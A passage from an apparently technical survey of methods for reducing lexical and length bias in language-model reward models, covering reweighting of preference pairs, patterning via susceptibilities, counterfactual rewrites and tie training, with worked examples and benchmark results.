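Reweighting the pairs so that the word wins 56% overall can still leave some of the bias in place. In the earlier variant where raters like the word, it wins 122 of the 200 pairs. Multiplying the weight of every win by 112/122 and of every loss by 88/78 would give exactly 56%, but a reward model that recognises quality would still give the word a credit of 0.11, down from 0.32. This is because the new weights also reduce the influence of pairs in which the word is in the better response. With that mix of pairs, quality alone would give the word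 only about 54% of the wins.

The remedy is to set the target separately for pairs in which the word is in the better response and pairs in which it is in the worse one:

| Word is in the | Actual wins and losses | Target wins and losses | Weight of a win | Weight of a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better response | 102 and 18 | 96 and 24 | 0.94 | 1.33 |
| Worse response | 20 and 60 | 16 and 64 | 0.80 | 1.07 |

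These weights reduce the word's credit to zero, and the effective sample size is still 197 out of 200. The hard part is obtaining a measure of quality that is free of the raters' bias.

Without such a measure, a developer might settle for a partial correction. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, use one for length. If f is the share of pairs in which the chosen response is at least as long as the rejected one, they adjust it to

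new share = e^(f/τ) / (e^(f/τ) + e^((1−f)/τ)).

The temperature, τ, controls the strength of the correction. When f is 90%, a temperature of 1 gives a share of 69%, and higher temperatures bring it closer to 50%. A temperature below about 0.36 would make the imbalance worse by raising the share above 90%. Adjusting the temperature is a convenient way to choose a compromise, but the formula can't be used to determine which temperature is right.

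A developer may also have a target for how often the finished model uses the word. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* that raw frequency is a poor guide. They recommend comparing a model's prose with writing that has a similar purpose and audience, and asking whether the word expresses a necessary distinction. For "intricate" in abstracts, the comparison could be with human-written abstracts from the same field.

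This comparison gives a rate of use, which is not the same as a share of wins. The formula for how optimization magnifies a reward connects the two. If the model already uses the word at the right rate before preference training, the word should win half the comparisons between equally good responses, so that training leaves the rate alone. If fine-tuning has left the model using the word ten times too often, preference training must cut the odds to a tenth, which requires

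p / (1 − p) = 0.1^β.

A response containing the word should win about 44% of comparisons with equally good responses that lack it when β is 0.1, and 48.8% when β is 0.02. Both figures depend on training reaching its theoretical optimum, so the developer would still have to count the words in the model's output after training.

### Tests of balancing on length

Most of the evidence on balancing concerns response length. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran an early test on three datasets in *A Long Way to Go*. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to questions. Stack's preferences are inferred from upvotes on a technical question-and-answer site. RLCD is synthetic: a language model wrote the better and worse replies under different instructions.

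Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs by how much longer or shorter the chosen response was than the rejected one, in steps of ten tokens. They compared each group with its opposite, such as 20 tokens longer with 20 tokens shorter, and randomly removed pairs from the larger group until the two were the same size. They then trained reward models on the original and balanced data.

| Dataset | Longer response wins | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, balanced data | Correlation of reward with length, original | Correlation, balanced |
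|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 52.6% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 61.9% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Balancing nearly eliminated the correlation with length on two datasets, but accuracy fell on all three. On WebGPT, the only one with human labels, the balanced reward model was barely better than chance and did worse than always picking the longer response. Part of the drop may come from having less data, since matching can keep at most about 89% of the pairs in WebGPT, 81% in Stack and 74% in RLCD. Accuracy would also fall if the test pairs still favoured longer responses, because the balanced model could no longer gain accuracy by preferring them.

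On RLCD, balancing the lengths barely changed the correlation between length and reward. Singhal and colleagues found that their reward models learned little from most pairs, and that the confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer response. They suspect that a few easy pairs dominate training. The correlation is an imperfect measure of bias, since longer responses may earn higher rewards for their content.

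The effect on the finished language models was just as uneven. With the balanced Stack reward model, outputs averaged 148 tokens after reinforcement learning, compared with 257 with standard training and 203 before reinforcement learning. Language models acting as simulated judges preferred the shorter outputs 57% of the time. On RLCD, the average length fell only from 94 to 82 tokens, and the judges preferred the new outputs 44% of the time. Singhal and colleagues report no such result for WebGPT.

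*Olmo 3* describes a simpler intervention on a larger scale. Its preference data came from AI judges and from pairing a large model's responses with a small model's, not from human raters. Chosen responses were often much longer than rejected ones, and the gap was more than about 540 tokens in a fifth of the pairs. For the chat and multi-turn data, the researchers kept only pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens.

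DPO on the filtered data produced a model that wrote much shorter answers but scored lower on mathematics benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, however, it outperformed the model trained without the length limit, and its training was more stable. The researchers suggest that shorter answers let the 7-billion-parameter model make better use of the 8,000 tokens available at that stage.

Capping the length difference between responses does not guarantee balance, because the chosen response can still be the longer one in most of the remaining pairs. A similar cap for vocabulary would drop pairs in which one response has many more listed words than the other. For a single word counted only as present or absent, the strictest cap would drop every pair in which only one response contains the word.

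Zhang and colleagues trained small reward models to select data, using both their temperature formula for sampling and a direct penalty on length. Removing both corrections made the selected data less useful, but they did not test the sampling separately.

Other researchers correct the reward model instead of the data. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) regard the two approaches as complementary, since a change to the data can work with existing training objectives. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) corrects the reward model and checks the result by measuring accuracy separately for pairs in which the longer response won and pairs in which the shorter one did. A reward model that relies on length does well on the first group and badly on the second. The paper also cautions that shorter responses are not always better.

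The same check would work for words, but equal accuracy is not always the right goal. In the original 200 pairs for "intricate", a reward model that always picks the better response matches the raters' choice in 86% of the pairs where they preferred the response with the word, and in 73% of the pairs where they preferred the one without it. The word has no effect on the model's choices, but there is still a 13-point gap because the better response contains the word more often than the worse one.

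### Tests on words

No one appears to have filtered or weighted human preference pairs by the words in them, trained a model on the result and published how often it used those words. Juzek and Ward, who proposed adjusting the data, infer from how much Llama overuses certain words that its developers screened for them too weakly or not at all. In 2026, Juzek and colleagues still said that mitigation "remains to be developed further".

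The closest training test is *Antislop* (2025), which automatically finds the patterns a model overuses, generates a training set from them and trains the model to avoid them. Its training method, FTPO, stops widening the gap between a preferred token and the overused one once the gap is large enough, which limits other changes to the model. FTPO outperformed DPO on the paper's measures. The project also includes a tool that blocks the patterns as the model writes. It suppressed all of them, but with lists of 1,000 to 8,000 patterns it slowed generation by 69% to 96%, which is a strong reason to prefer training.

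These results show that training can reduce overused words when the data are made for that purpose. The training examples did not come from raters, so the results do not show whether rebalancing existing human ratings would have the same effect. The tests also focused on creative writing, and the paper calls for human raters to confirm its measures of quality.

Changes to commercial models are hard to use as evidence. Wu and colleagues report that on 25 September 2026 Xiaomi replaced its MiMo-V2.6-Pro model with a version altered to reduce repetition, under the same name. Anyone comparing the model's vocabulary before and after the change would need to know the date of each response.

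To test weighting directly, researchers could train three copies of the same model checkpoint, one on the original pairs, one on pairs weighted by word, and one on a random subset as large as the weighted data's effective sample size. The random subset would help separate the effect of balance from the effect of having less information. The researchers would then count the listed words in new responses and compare the quality of those responses. They should also count words that are not on the list, since a model that uses "goblin" less may use "troll" more.

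## Weighting pairs by their measured effect on the reward model

To weight pairs by their words, a developer must choose the words first. If the developer can measure lexical bias in a trained reward model, they can instead estimate how much each preference pair contributes to that bias and weight the pairs accordingly.

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) used influence functions to find bad labels. An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example were given more weight. The researchers flipped some labels in Anthropic's helpfulness data to create a bias towards length or sycophancy, and influence functions detected the flipped pairs better than any other method they tried.

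Patterning goes further and turns the estimates into a weight for every pair. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) introduced the method on small models and artificial tasks, such as classifying bracket sequences. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) then applied it to a 9-billion-parameter reward model and corrected a bias toward long and heavily formatted responses, rather than particular words.

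### A test that separates style from correctness

Patterning needs a test that measures the bias. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) provides one, built from 1,327 prompts about chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect response, which may differ very little. In one example, the incorrect response links Schrödinger's cat to quantum "entanglement" instead of "superposition". A reward model scored the correct response 4.48 and the incorrect one 4.47, but it scored a longer incorrect version 4.66.

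Every response comes in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing each correct version with each incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The correct response has the richer style in the three Easy comparisons, the incorrect response has it in the three Hard ones, and the styles match in the three Normal ones. A reward model that ignored style would score about equally on Easy and Hard. One of the best models at the time scored 46.6% on Hard, which is worse than guessing.

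The correct answers in RM-Bench are known, so it provides the independent measure of quality that conditional balance requires. Establishing quality for its 1,327 prompts is also much easier than doing so for every pair in a training set.

### From measurements to weights

Wang and colleagues first trained an ordinary reward model, starting from Google's Gemma 2 9B, on the public dataset Skywork-Reward-Preference. They removed pairs in which truncation had made both responses identical, which left 74,508 pairs.

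Next, they sampled 400 slight variations of the trained model, in four runs of 100. In each run, they repeatedly adjusted the model's parameters, adding random noise while keeping them close to their trained values and favouring values that fit the training data well.

For each sampled model, they measured the loss on every training pair and the average loss on each RM-Bench split. The effect of pair j on a split is its susceptibility:

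χ_j = −Cov(φ, ℓ_j − L).

Here φ is the loss on the split, ℓ_j is the loss on pair j, L is the average training loss, and Cov is the covariance across the sampled models. The term "susceptibility" comes from physics, where it measures, for example, how strongly a magnetic field magnetises a material. *Structural Inference* (2025) had already applied susceptibility to small language models.

A covariance can predict the effect of extra weight because of how the sampling works. Apart from the factor that keeps samples near the trained model, a model's probability is proportional to e^(−nβL), where n is the number of pairs and β is a constant. Shifting a small share h of the total weight to pair j multiplies that probability by e^(−nβh(ℓ_j − L)), which is roughly 1 − nβh(ℓ_j − L). The average of φ therefore changes by about

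−nβh × Cov(φ, ℓ_j − L) = nβh × χ_j.

Giving a pair extra weight favours the models that fit it unusually well. If those models also have a high loss on Hard comparisons, the extra weight raises the expected loss on those comparisons.

The developer then chooses a target, dμ, which lists the desired change in loss for each split, and solves the relationship in reverse:

ρ_j = 1 + α(χ⁺dμ)_j.

ρ_j is the weight of pair j, and α sets the strength of the correction. χ is now a table of all the susceptibilities, with one row per split and one column per pair, and χ⁺ is its pseudo-inverse. With three splits and 74,508 pairs, many sets of weights would produce the same predicted change, and the pseudo-inverse selects the one with the smallest sum of squared adjustments. Unlike the word-balancing weights, patterning weights can be negative.

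The last step is to train a new reward model on the weighted pairs.

### An example with two pairs

Suppose a dataset has only two pairs. The chosen response is the longer one in pair A and the shorter one in pair B. Sampling produces two models:

| Model | Loss on A | Loss on B | Average training loss | Loss on Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on length | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Does not rely on length | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

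The two models fit the training data equally well. For pair A, ℓ − L is −0.3 in the first model and −0.1 in the second, so it is lower in the model with the higher Hard loss. Its covariance with the Hard loss is −0.02, which makes the susceptibility 0.02 for A and −0.02 for B.

If the target is to lower the Hard loss, with dμ = −1, the weights are

ρ_A = 1 − 25α and ρ_B = 1 + 25α.

With α at 0.02, A has a weight of 0.5 and B a weight of 1.5. The average weighted loss is now 0.85 for the model that relies on length and 0.75 for the model that does not, so training favours the second. With α at 0.06, A has a weight of −0.5.

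### Negative weights and swapped labels

A negative weight does not work in the usual training loss, because a model could lower the loss without limit by getting that pair more and more wrong. Wang and colleagues instead swap the pair's chosen and rejected responses and make the weight positive. In the example, pair A would have a weight of 0.5, and the shorter response would now be marked as chosen.

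They describe the swap as a heuristic. It changes the strength of the pair's effect by a factor of e^f, where f is the originally chosen response's lead in the model's scores. If that lead is 2 points, the swapped pair affects the model 7.4 times as strongly as it would under the formula.

In the main experiment, about 5.3% of the pairs (roughly 3,900) had negative weights. Swapping their labels reverses the recorded judgements, which is justified only if those judgements do not reflect genuine preferences. But most of the judgements were not human. Only 6,533 of the 74,508 pairs came from HelpSteer2, which humans annotated, while 71% came from the synthetic Magpie datasets. In one of these, with 22,624 pairs, an instruction-tuned model wrote the chosen responses and a base model wrote the rejected ones.

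Setting negative weights to zero would drop those pairs without swapping their chosen and rejected responses. Comparing the two methods would show how much of the improvement depends on the swaps.

### Results on RM-Bench

Wang and colleagues tried several targets and strengths and selected a target of (2, −1, −2) for the Easy, Normal and Hard losses, with α at 250. They deliberately chose a target that raises the Easy loss, because part of the ordinary model's success on Easy comes from its preference for style. The table gives average accuracy over five training runs and includes a gentler setting, with a target of (4, −1, −2) and α at 100.

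| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Selected target | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Gentler setting | 80.8% | 69.8% | 51.5% | 67.4% | 77.2% |

With the selected target, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard and fell by 14.0 on Easy, which narrowed the gap between them from 45.2 points to 17.0. Overall accuracy barely changed, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 points, so the new model was no better at recognising correct responses. It made fewer mistakes when style favoured the wrong response and more when style favoured the correct one, as one would expect from a model that relies less on style.

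The overall gap conceals large differences between types of prompt:

| Type of prompt | Easy minus Hard, ordinary training | Easy minus Hard, selected target |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 60.6 | −0.4 |
| Code | 43.9 | 43.8 |
| Mathematics | 67.3 | 42.1 |
| Safety, should refuse | 2.2 | −7.0 |
| Safety, should answer | 21.4 | −36.9 |

The preference for style disappeared in chat, did not change in code, and reversed on safety prompts that the model should answer. Chat has only 129 prompts but accounts for about 9 of the 14.2 points gained on Hard, because the overall score weights chat, code, mathematics and safety equally.

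RM-Bench both defines the bias and measures the correction, so an improvement on it is weaker evidence than an improvement on an unrelated test. RewardBench 2 has independent prompts, but it is only a partial check because Wang and colleagues consulted its scores when they chose the target and strength.

The correction is also much larger than the theory covers. The formula is accurate for small changes in weights, but at these settings it predicts changes in loss about as large as the losses themselves. Wang and colleagues therefore use the formula only to choose the direction of the correction, and they find a suitable strength by experiment.

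Better data can improve Hard accuracy without reducing Easy accuracy. Wang and colleagues cite an 8-billion-parameter reward model, trained on a new set of 40 million pairs, that scores 97.6% on Easy and 93.5% on Hard. Reweighting gives a much smaller improvement, but it needs no new pairs.

### Tracing a side effect to short refusals

The largest side effect was on safety prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. For these prompts, the correct response is a helpful answer and the incorrect one is a refusal. Accuracy on Easy comparisons of this type fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

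Wang and colleagues suspected that the correction for length was responsible, since a helpful answer is usually longer than a refusal. They searched the training data for phrases typical of refusals and found 2,112 pairs in which only the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen response was more than twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. More than a quarter had negative weights, which swapped their labels and trained the model to prefer the refusal.

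The difference in length accounts for only about 60% of the reduction in weight. Pairs with a similar difference in length but no refusal on the rejected side had an average weight of 0.56.

To test the explanation, Wang and colleagues reset the 2,112 weights to 1 and trained again. The drop on these Easy comparisons shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, while the overall gain on Hard stayed about the same, at 14.6 points. Fewer than 3% of the pairs had caused most of the drop. Because every weight belongs to a specific pair, developers can investigate other side effects the same way.

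### A more detailed target

Wang and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem by measuring the three losses separately for each of the five prompt types, which gives a target with fifteen parts. Within each type, the target raises the Easy loss and lowers the Hard loss by equal amounts, and leaves the Normal loss unchanged.

With this target, Easy accuracy on harmless safety prompts fell by only 1.7 points. Hard accuracy rose by 10.2 points overall, and the RM-Bench average rose by 1.7. But accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points, about three times as much as with the simpler target. Improving on RM-Bench, which defines the target, while getting worse on a separate benchmark may be a sign of overfitting.

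The weights were also more extreme, and 18.1% of them were negative, which reversed about 13,500 labels. If the weights follow a bell curve, the effective sample size is roughly 67% of the dataset, compared with 78% for the simpler target.

### Does measuring effects work better than measuring length?

Longer chosen responses tended to receive lower weights, but the correlation was only −0.23, so length explains about 5% of the variation. Counting words would take far less computation, but it would not reproduce the selected weights. Formatting had weaker correlations with the weights, and these nearly vanished among pairs of similar length.

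Wang and colleagues tested a weighting based only on the difference in word count. In a single run, Easy accuracy fell to 46.3% and Hard accuracy rose to 72.0%, so the model had become biased against long responses. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 9.4 points.

However, this length weighting was harsh. Patterning weights fall by an average of about 0.13 for each standard deviation of extra length in the chosen response. The length-only weights fall by about 2.5, or 19 times as much, although pairs more than one standard deviation from the average keep a weight of 1. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a different strength might work better, so the result rules out only this crude weighting, and a well-tuned one might still match patterning.

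### Reusing the weights on other models

Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, so it would help if other models could use the same weights. Wang and colleagues applied the weights from Gemma 2 9B to three other models without recalculating them. With the selected three-part target, Hard accuracy rose by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 points for Gemma 2 27B. Their RewardBench 2 scores fell by 3.2 and 2.2 points, which were larger drops than the original model's.

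For Llama 3.1 8B, Hard accuracy rose by only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6, so the gain could be due to chance. The weights seem to capture something about the pairs that matters across sizes of Gemma, but developers cannot assume they will work for another model family.

### Weights for general accuracy

Other methods learn weights to make a reward model more accurate overall, not to correct a particular bias. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DORM*, start with

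w = e^(u − γq),

where u measures how much the model's predictions vary when random parts of it are switched off, q measures how far they disagree with the label, and γ sets the penalty for disagreement. Examples that the model is unsure about count for more, and examples with labels it contradicts count for less. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a small validation set.

To save computation, Zhang and colleagues assign weights to whole datasets, not individual examples. Their reward model, trained on 50,000 examples, scored 90.5% on RewardBench, about the same as models trained on at least ten times as much data.

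The two methods weighted some of the same datasets differently. DORM reduced the weight of OffsetBias, a dataset designed to counter stylistic biases, from 0.16 to 0.06, and raised that of HelpSteer2 from 0.26 to 0.32. Patterning gave OffsetBias an above-average weight and HelpSteer2 a below-average one. A pair's usefulness depends on what the developer wants to improve.

Applying DORM's starting formula to individual pairs could strengthen a lexical bias. If responses containing "intricate" win most of their discordant pairs, a model will tend to predict that they win. The pairs in which they lose will then show more disagreement and receive less weight. The filter in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) carries a similar risk because it favours pairs with a large difference in reward, and rewarding the word can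 widen that difference.

### Editing the reward model instead of the data

The closest published comparison for patterning is *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which corrects an existing reward model without retraining it. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Sun, Yu and colleagues compared 500 responses with and without Markdown formatting, identified the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting, and set those features to zero whenever the reward model scored a response.

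Across six reward models, Hard accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points and Easy accuracy fell by 5.1. When Sun and colleagues used pairs from RM-Bench to find the features, one model gained 13.2 points on Hard and lost 6.9 on Easy. Patterning's gain of 14.2 points on Hard was similar, but its loss on Easy was twice as large. The comparison is approximate because the reward models differ.

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits only the final scoring layer of the reward model. This improved Hard accuracy by an average of 8.3 points across five models. Language models trained with an edited reward model were also less verbose and less sycophantic, at similar quality. Patterning has no equivalent result for language models because Wang and colleagues tested only reward models.

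One potential advantage of patterning is that its weights apply to the preference data, so developers could also use them in DPO, which has no separate reward model to edit. This would still need testing, since weights that worked for Gemma did little for Llama.

### What a test for words would need

None of these results concerns an overused word. In the closest experiment, Sun and colleagues had a language model insert polite phrases such as "glad to help" into the incorrect responses of 200 mathematics and coding pairs. The reward model's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 61.0%, and suppressing features related to politeness raised it to 66.0%. These changes amount to nine or ten pairs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

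Applying patterning to "intricate" would require a version of RM-Bench that varies whether responses contain the word, instead of varying their length and formatting. Only the correct response would contain it in Easy comparisons, and only the incorrect one in Hard comparisons. In Normal comparisons, both responses or neither would contain it. The aim would be equal accuracy on Easy and Hard, since a model that did better on Hard would have learned to penalise the word.

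Susceptibilities would probably be harder to estimate for individual words than for length. With 400 independent samples, unrelated quantities typically show a chance correlation of about 0.05 in either direction, and a single pair's effect on one word could easily be weaker than that. Combining many pairs would reduce the noise, but only if enough of them affect how the model scores the word.

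## Adding pairs that differ only in wording

A developer can rewrite a response to create a comparison that the dataset lacks, such as two responses that differ only in whether they use the word "intricate". The label on the new pair determines whether training makes the model avoid the word or ignore it.

### Two ways to label the same rewrite

A developer can pair the sentence "The treaty rests on an intricate compromise" with a copy that uses "complicated" instead of "intricate". In the usual form of a counterfactual pair, the developer always marks the copy as chosen and the version with "intricate" as rejected. Alternatively, the developer can mark each version as chosen half of the time, which makes the pair a tie, so the choice of word makes no difference.

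Let w be the word's credit, the number of points by which the version with "intricate" outscores the other. The Bradley–Terry losses are

word loses: −log σ(−w)

tie: −½ log σ(w) − ½ log σ(−w).

Training moves w in the direction that lowers the loss. The push on w is −σ(w) when the word loses and −½ tanh(w/2) for a tie. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and passes through zero at w = 0.

| Current credit of the word | Push if the word loses | Push from a tie |
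|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.95 | −0.45 |
| 0.32 | −0.58 | −0.08 |
| 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| −1 | −0.27 | +0.23 |
| −3 | −0.05 | +0.45 |

A pair labelled as a tie moves the credit the model gives a word towards zero, whether that credit is positive or negative, and has no effect once the credit reaches zero. A pair in which the version with the word loses still lowers the credit at that point, at half the pair's maximum strength, so enough of these pairs will make the model avoid the word.

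In the example of 200 pairs with raters who like "intricate", the word has a credit of 0.32. Suppose a developer adds pairs that differ only in the word and fits the Bradley–Terry model again:

| Pairs added | Credit if the word always loses | Credit if the pairs are ties |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 19 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| 100 | −0.86 | 0.17 |
| 400 | −2.22 | 0.07 |

Nineteen counterfactual pairs remove the bias exactly, but a developer would have to measure the word's credit to find that number. With 100 pairs, a response containing "intricate" would win only 30% of comparisons with equally good responses. Ties reduce the bias more slowly but cannot overcorrect it. If the raters were indifferent to the word all along, ties leave its credit at zero, whereas twenty counterfactual pairs would lower it to −0.29.

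### Counterfactual pairs and jargon

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used counterfactual pairs to correct reward models for five features: length, structure (the use of lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Of these, jargon is closest to word choice. One of their examples changes a plain statement that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure to say that it "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis".

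Measuring the biases first required test pairs that differed in a single feature. GPT-4o answered 100 questions for each feature, rewrote each answer to strengthen the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove it. The test compares the two rewrites, not the original answer, because rewriting can have side effects, such as smoother grammar, and both rewrites are subject to them. This procedure comes from an earlier method called RATE.

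Three people judged each test pair, and their majority vote set the human label. For four of the features, the judges were fluent English speakers in the United States and the United Kingdom, with 300 per feature. The questions about vagueness required knowledge of language technology, so three of the researchers judged those pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then calculated two figures for each feature:

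skew = share of pairs in which the model scores the version with more of the feature higher

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's.

Ideally, miscalibration is zero and the model's skew equals the human skew, which need not be 50%. A model can match the human skew and still have high miscalibration if it chooses jargon as often as people do but in different answers.

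On average, four reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, and their skew differed from the human skew by 20.5 percentage points. Human choices had an average correlation of −0.12 with the amount of a feature, so people slightly disliked these features overall. A reward model favoured them, with an average correlation of +0.36.

For jargon, the models' skew was 47.5% and the human skew was 20.9%. People clearly preferred plain wording, while the models were close to indifferent. The models' miscalibration on jargon exceeded 50%. Two judges choosing jargon independently at these rates would disagree about 49% of the time, so the models' choices gave almost no information about which jargon people would accept.

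All four models were trained on the Skywork preference collection, which also supplied the pairs for patterning. In a sample of 2,500 of its pairs, the response with jargon was chosen in 54.4% of the pairs that differed on jargon, and the structured response was chosen in 65.5% of the pairs that differed on structure. Bharadwaj and colleagues treat these labels as human choices, but most pairs in the collection are synthetic.

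The gap between 54.4% in the training data and 20.9% in the test is a reason to rewrite responses instead of only counting features. In ordinary pairs, people can choose the response with jargon without liking the jargon, as happened with "intricate" in the original 200 pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people notice a feature more when it is the main difference between two answers. Their test cannot separate these explanations, and it also used different judges.

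#### Results of the correction

Bharadwaj and colleagues built the training pairs from Skywork pairs in which neither response had the feature. They had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected response and left the chosen response unchanged. For jargon, they made 750 such pairs and added 250 ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) to keep the data realistic. They then trained the existing reward models further on this set.

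These pairs differ in quality as well as wording, because the chosen response was already the better one. The difference in quality weakens the push on the feature. If the better response leads by 1.39 points, as in the earlier example, the push on a word with no credit is −0.20 instead of −0.50. That is not zero, so too many of these pairs can still create an aversion to the word.

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between model and human skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench barely changed. The features responded very differently, however:

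| Feature | Change in skew, points | Change in miscalibration, points | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for jargon and vagueness are clearly distinguishable from chance. The increases for structure and sycophancy may be noise, but one would expect them from pairs in which the feature always loses. Before the correction, the models chose structured answers about as often as people did, and chose sycophantic answers less often than people did. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases to overcorrection.

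On jargon, the correction brought the models' skew to about 22%, almost exactly the human rate. If the models and people chose independently at these rates, they would disagree on about 34% of pairs, and the models' miscalibration was still above 33%. The models had apparently learned to choose jargon less often, but not to recognise when people find it appropriate.

About a thousand pairs were enough to change the reward models' preference about wording, which is encouraging for correcting lexical bias. But the study targeted jargon, and the result may not extend to words that aren't technical, such as "delve" and "underscore." The study also tested only reward models, so it does not show whether a language model trained with a corrected reward model would write more plainly.

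### How much comes from the targeting?

Further training on any good preference data might improve a reward model, so He, Wu and colleagues (2026) included a control for this in *RewardExplainer*. They also searched for biases automatically instead of starting from a list.

The method trains a language model, the explainer, to propose reasons why a reward model scored one response above another. A second language model tests each reason by adding the behaviour it names to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. If the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it, the reason becomes a positive example for training the explainer further. For one reward model, 48.4% of the trained explainer's reasons passed both tests, compared with 35.6% of GPT-4o's.

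From 50 response pairs, He and colleagues identified six behaviours that could raise a score without improving the answer. One of them, "polished prestige style", is close to lexical bias. In their example, "You can expect around 70% accuracy" becomes "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%". This style resembles the "language of prestige" that Ming and colleagues suggested.

To correct the biases, He and colleagues had GPT-4o add these behaviours to rejected responses, then kept only the pairs in which the chosen response was still substantively better. They trained three reward models on these targeted pairs and, as a control, on the same number of ordinary preference pairs. RewardHackBench tests whether a reward model favours responses for superficial features, and one of its categories covers style.

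| Reward model | Test | Original | Ordinary pairs added | Targeted pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | All categories | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX | Style | 74.6 | 79.8 | 78.8 |
| RM-Mistral | All categories | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral | Style | 72.0 | 75.7 | 75.1 |
| Skywork V2 | All categories | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork V2 | Style | 80.3 | 79.8 | 79.8 |

The targeted pairs gave the best overall score for every model, but ordinary pairs alone produced 60% to 71% of the gain. In the style category, the targeted pairs did no better than ordinary ones for any of the three models. On another test, JudgeBiasBench, the targeted pairs beat ordinary pairs by 5.3 and 4.4 points for two of the models, but by only 0.3 for the third.

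These results make it harder to interpret the study of jargon, which compared the corrected models only with the originals. General training would probably not halve the skew towards jargon, but it could explain some of the improvement in miscalibration.

### Neutral pairs from unrelated questions

Training on ties requires pairs of equally good responses. An early method, RRM (robust reward model training), obtains these pairs without rewriting any responses. It takes two responses written for other prompts and labels them a tie for the current prompt. If neither response answers the current prompt, neither should be preferred for its style.

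Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, combined this idea with pairs that differ in quality. Their method, Crome, first asks a language model which attributes make an answer good, such as factual accuracy or relevance. The model then improves or worsens an answer on one attribute at a time to create causal pairs, in which the better version is labeled as preferred. Crome also creates neutral pairs by placing pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labeling them as ties.

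The causal pairs may reduce lexical bias as much as the neutral ones, because a reward model that detects accuracy directly would rely less on particular words as signs of quality.

Srivastava and colleagues used ordinary training, RRM and Crome to train Bradley–Terry reward models on the same preference data. The models that started from Gemma 2 9B scored 79.1% on RewardBench with ordinary training, 83.5% with RRM and 85.5% with Crome. Most of Crome's lead over RRM came from safety prompts, where Crome scored 84.1% and RRM scored 73.1%. On difficult chat prompts, Crome scored 65.8%, below RRM's 69.2%.

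A more relevant test for wording is reWordBench, which changes the inputs in ways that should not affect the ranking, such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. With a reward model that reads both responses together, Crome outperformed the other methods on 21 of 23 such changes, with an overall gain of up to 9.1 points.

The responses in RRM's ties and Crome's main neutral pairs differ in content as well as wording. A reward model could fit these ties by giving every irrelevant answer the same low score while still rewarding "intricate" in relevant ones. These pairs may help with general robustness, but they address a bias toward a particular word only indirectly.

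Srivastava and colleagues also tried ties closer to the treaty example. In one version, a language model paraphrased an answer. In another, it rewrote the rejected answer to match the chosen one's content but kept the rejected answer's style. Every kind of neutral pair they added gave better results than causal pairs alone. Unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench, while matching the content worked best on reWordBench, where it did 12.5% better than RRM. The reWordBench result is probably the better guide when the aim is to make a reward model less sensitive to wording.

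### Tie training

In Moya and colleagues' theory, spurious credit comes from mean bias and leakage from quality. As a remedy, they propose tie training, which adds pairs of equally good responses that differ in their spurious features and picks each pair's winner at random. These pairs can be used in DPO or reward model training without changing the loss, whereas RRM's reward models need a special label for ties.

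The preference labels for these pairs have to be random, or each pair has to appear with both preference orders. If the response containing "intricate" were always labeled as preferred, the added pairs would create a bias toward that word.

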